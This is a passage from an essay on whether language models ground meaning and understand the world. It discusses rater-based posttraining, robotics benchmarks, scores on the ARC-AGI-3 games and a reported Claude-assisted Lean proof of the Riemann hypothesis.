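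Coelho Mollo and Millière put more weight on posttraining, especially on people's ratings of answers. Suppose someone asks whether to pour boiling water on an icy windscreen, and a rater prefers the reply that the glass may crack. Training then strengthens the internal states that led to that reply, partly because the reply correctly describes how glass behaves. On their view, this training can give a state a function that concerns the world, although the model has never seen glass. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that they also accept that some models can achieve this in limited domains without human ratings.

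If they are right, grounding does not require images or a body. Having both is also not enough, because the network trained on sensorigraphs has the records of bodies but lacks the right kind of history.

Raters reward answers that look right, which may not be right. If raters prefer confident answers, training may give a state the function of sounding sure, and philosophers can dispute what that state means just as they dispute whether the frog's state means "fly" or "food". Checked answers leave less room for such doubts in arithmetic, where passing the check and being right nearly always coincide. But the state would then track something like the product of two numbers, which doesn't help show that the model's word "windscreen" is about windscreens. The argument also relies on theories that make selection essential to content, which many philosophers reject.

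Coelho Mollo and Millière dispute the premise that a text-only model's states cannot be about the world. They do not claim that any model understands language or has a mind, and they leave open whether anything in the model amounts to a judgment.

### Must experience replace human text?

A rater may like a cake recipe without having baked the cake. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, raised a similar problem in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They argued that a system rewarded according to human opinion cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They wanted rewards to come from results, such as how the cake tasted, and systems to learn from long streams of their own actions. They added that human text contains human mistakes. A system trained on what people thought 5,000 years ago might explain a physical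 event by spirits, and only experiments could teach it otherwise.

This is a good argument against relying on ratings, but a weaker one against checked answers, where the reward already comes from a result. One of the essay's own examples, the theorem-proving program AlphaProof, started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and went far beyond them, producing a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

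LeCun, who had argued alongside Browning that most knowledge is not in words, proposed another remedy in his 2022 paper on autonomous machine intelligence. Ma and Narayanan place the paper in a middle position on whether intelligence requires a body. In their reading, a system would need something like a body, though not a physical one, and could become intelligent by acting in a physics simulation and building its own model of the world. Ma and Narayanan themselves think a digital environment would be enough, without any body.

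Until recently, systems that learned mainly from text were poor at moving things, as both remedies suggest they should be. In July 2026 Anthropic tested general-purpose models on LIBERO, a set of tasks for a robot arm. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that the best of them succeeded 5.5 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for a specialized robot model.

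Two months later GPT-6 Astra could specify the exact positions of a robot's gripper. In one test, it succeeded in placing a block in a bowl 95 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5. An OpenAI employee gave it a cheap arm and some brushes, and on the fifth try it painted a good likeness of the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. It briefly ranked first on the robot benchmark RoboDojo, ahead of models built for robotics. According to Mowshowitz, its November successor scored 41 percent on another robotics benchmark, Ember-0, where the previous record was 20 percent.

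These results count against the idea that skill in using a hand must come from years of having one. According to Understanding Robots, some of the tasks were almost certainly not in Astra's training data. The results don't show that words alone can teach this skill, though, because Astra isn't a text-only model. Earlier tests found little sign that images help with verbal tasks, but one would expect them to matter a great deal for steering a gripper towards a block.

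Astra also stops for seconds at a time to work out its next movement, so it can't react in time to catch a falling cup. Specialized models are much faster. A well-known one, π0, plans a full second of movement in 73 milliseconds. In August the company Generalist showed that its model GEN-1.5 could learn a task from a single human demonstration. When a sheet of paper covered the bowl the model was supposed to put a block in, it removed the paper without being told to. The company's chief executive, Pete Florence, had worried that this kind of flexibility came only from language training, and took the result as a sign that physical data now contributed too.

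The next day, testers found that Anthropic's general-purpose model Opus 5 could also get the block into the covered bowl, though it took seven minutes, compared with seven seconds for a specialized model. So removing the paper is poor evidence that a system needs physical data, but the difference in speed suggests that such data, or a smaller model built for the purpose, helps a lot. Generalist had also combined physical data with language training. To make RT-2, the Google system that started this line of work in 2023, researchers took an existing language model with vision and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The evidence from robots favours adding experience to human text and gives little support for replacing that text.

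### Games without instructions

If models only recombine what others have written, as some people say, they should do badly when they have to find out something that nobody has written down.

ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing this. It is a set of small games, played in turns, that come without rules or a stated goal. A player has to press things, see what changes, guess what would count as winning and plan how to get there. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no instructions solved all 135 of them. Scoring depends on how many actions a player uses. For each level,

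score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needed 10 actions and a model needed 100, the model scores 1 percent for the level, so a low score can mean wasted moves as well as unsolved levels.

When the test came out in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.37 percent, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Later that spring the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reviewed 160 games played by two newer models. One error it found, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, was that the models kept mistaking new games for old ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 thought one game might be Breakout, with bricks, a paddle and a ball, when it was about combinations of keys. Opus 4.7 worked out within six moves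 that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but never realised that it had to line up the bucket first. These failures are close to what the sceptics would have predicted.

It did not last. The scores of OpenAI's models over the year were:

| Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March) | 0.26% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
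| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The adapted setup also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. François Chollet, who co-founded the prize, rules out setups made specially for the test. But he accepts general settings that any customer can use, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. Accepting those settings seems right, since few people would do well at a game if they forgot their reasoning after every move.

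The gap between the columns is also relevant to whether a conversation can give a model a reason. The model's weights don't change while it plays, so any information it gains about the rules must be in its notes, its retained reasoning or its current activations. Gottlieb and colleagues doubted that these temporary states could be a model's reasons, because they placed its beliefs in the weights. Yet removing some of those states lowers GPT-6.2 Astra's score by 30 points.

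GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play. Written rules can have no effect on a system's moves, as the results from the networks with swapped maze records showed. But a player that had not worked out the rules in some form would waste moves, so Astra's efficiency suggests that it had.

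A sceptic can still reply that the games use only very basic ideas, such as objects, shapes and numbers, which a model has already met in text and pictures. Developers may also have practised on similar games after March. Both points make the games less new as a type, but they don't explain how a model could know the rules of a particular game before trying it. People also come to the games with ideas about objects and numbers. If fitting familiar ideas to an unfamiliar situation is only recombination, then recombination is a good part of human thinking.

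The games are small and have definite rules, and the only penalty for a mistake is lost points. Goldstuck points out in *AI is now superior to humans* that ARC Prize itself says a near-perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

### A proof that nobody has read

A model that plays a new game has to discover something the game's designers already know, whereas nobody knows the answer to an unsolved problem in mathematics.

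The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a formula that goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss gives about 78,627, which is 129 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error for the primes up to *x* (from *x* = 2,657 on) is always less than

√x × ln x / 8π

For a million, this comes to about 550. Computers had confirmed such patterns over enormous ranges, but checking could never show that they hold for all numbers.

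On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A small program called the kernel does the checking. Several versions of the kernel exist in different programming languages, so a fault in one is unlikely to be in the others, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that by the next day, independent mathematicians had run the proof through several checkers and every step was valid. A team later compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*).

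Alpöge did much more than type in the question. He began with a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis in an easier area. Stepanov's method uses calculus to count how many times over a function equals zero at a point, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. In a letter quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge writes that he had the two of them combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, then guided them to the matching real setting. There they tried a chain of transformations called theta lifts, each of which partly substitutes for Stepanov's repeated zeros.

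From then on, Alpöge says, Claude "far outpaced me". As an example, he says that for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, which would be a thousand lifts for a million numbers. He expected that line to make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he took his account of those parts from a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". A draft in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages.

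Claude cannot have copied the proof, because nobody had written one. An Italian mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had been working without AI on a different argument, but it still had gaps when he released it. Claude also cannot have found the proof by trying lines of code at random, because even two choices for each of the 76,000 lines in the short version would give about 10²²⁸⁷⁸ candidates. Something had to tell promising steps from hopeless ones for most of the proof, including in places where Claude's human partner could not.

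Every proof is a recombination in the sense that each step follows from known axioms by known rules, so the more interesting question is whether this one contains new ideas. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people value the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new link between separate areas. Alpöge describes such a link, and he and Claude share the credit for it. Understanding AI reports that the proof is too long and too rough for anyone to say yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere. It also suggests that the ability behind the proof might not extend far beyond mathematics and code, which fits Marcus's point about what a program can check.

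In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object to the way people have celebrated the result. They hold that a proof should be intelligible and shareable, and should give mathematicians insight into why the theorem is true. A proof normally lets a mathematician check a claim without taking anyone's word for it, but this one has 17 million lines of code, so everyone has to trust the checkers. Weatherall and Wolfson, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue more generally that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value as knowledge.

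This fairly describes what mathematicians want, and for now the proof does not provide it. That may change. Alpöge expects the argument to be greatly simplified and plans to write it up properly, and two weeks after the announcement other mathematicians were still trying to make sense of it (Forshaw 2026, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*). But De Toffoli and Duede's complaint is about what people get from the proof. A thinker can produce a proof that is useless to its readers, as a genius with unreadable handwriting might.

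Saying that nobody understands the proof also assumes that Claude doesn't. Mathematicians could test that assumption by asking Claude to shorten the argument, identify which parts would still hold if the assumptions changed, or apply the method to a related problem. There is already some evidence of this kind, because the method also proves the generalized hypothesis, which covers a whole family of functions like Riemann's. Claude's ability to talk about the proof would be weaker evidence, since it has read a great deal of what mathematicians say.

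Lean's kernel checks all 17 million lines and accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by a rule that applies whatever the subject. That comes close to the bare inferential transitions of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, yet hardly anyone would say that Lean thinks. Claude found the steps, which Lean could not do. Anyone who agrees with Block will care about the search that led to the argument, but the code records only the finished argument.
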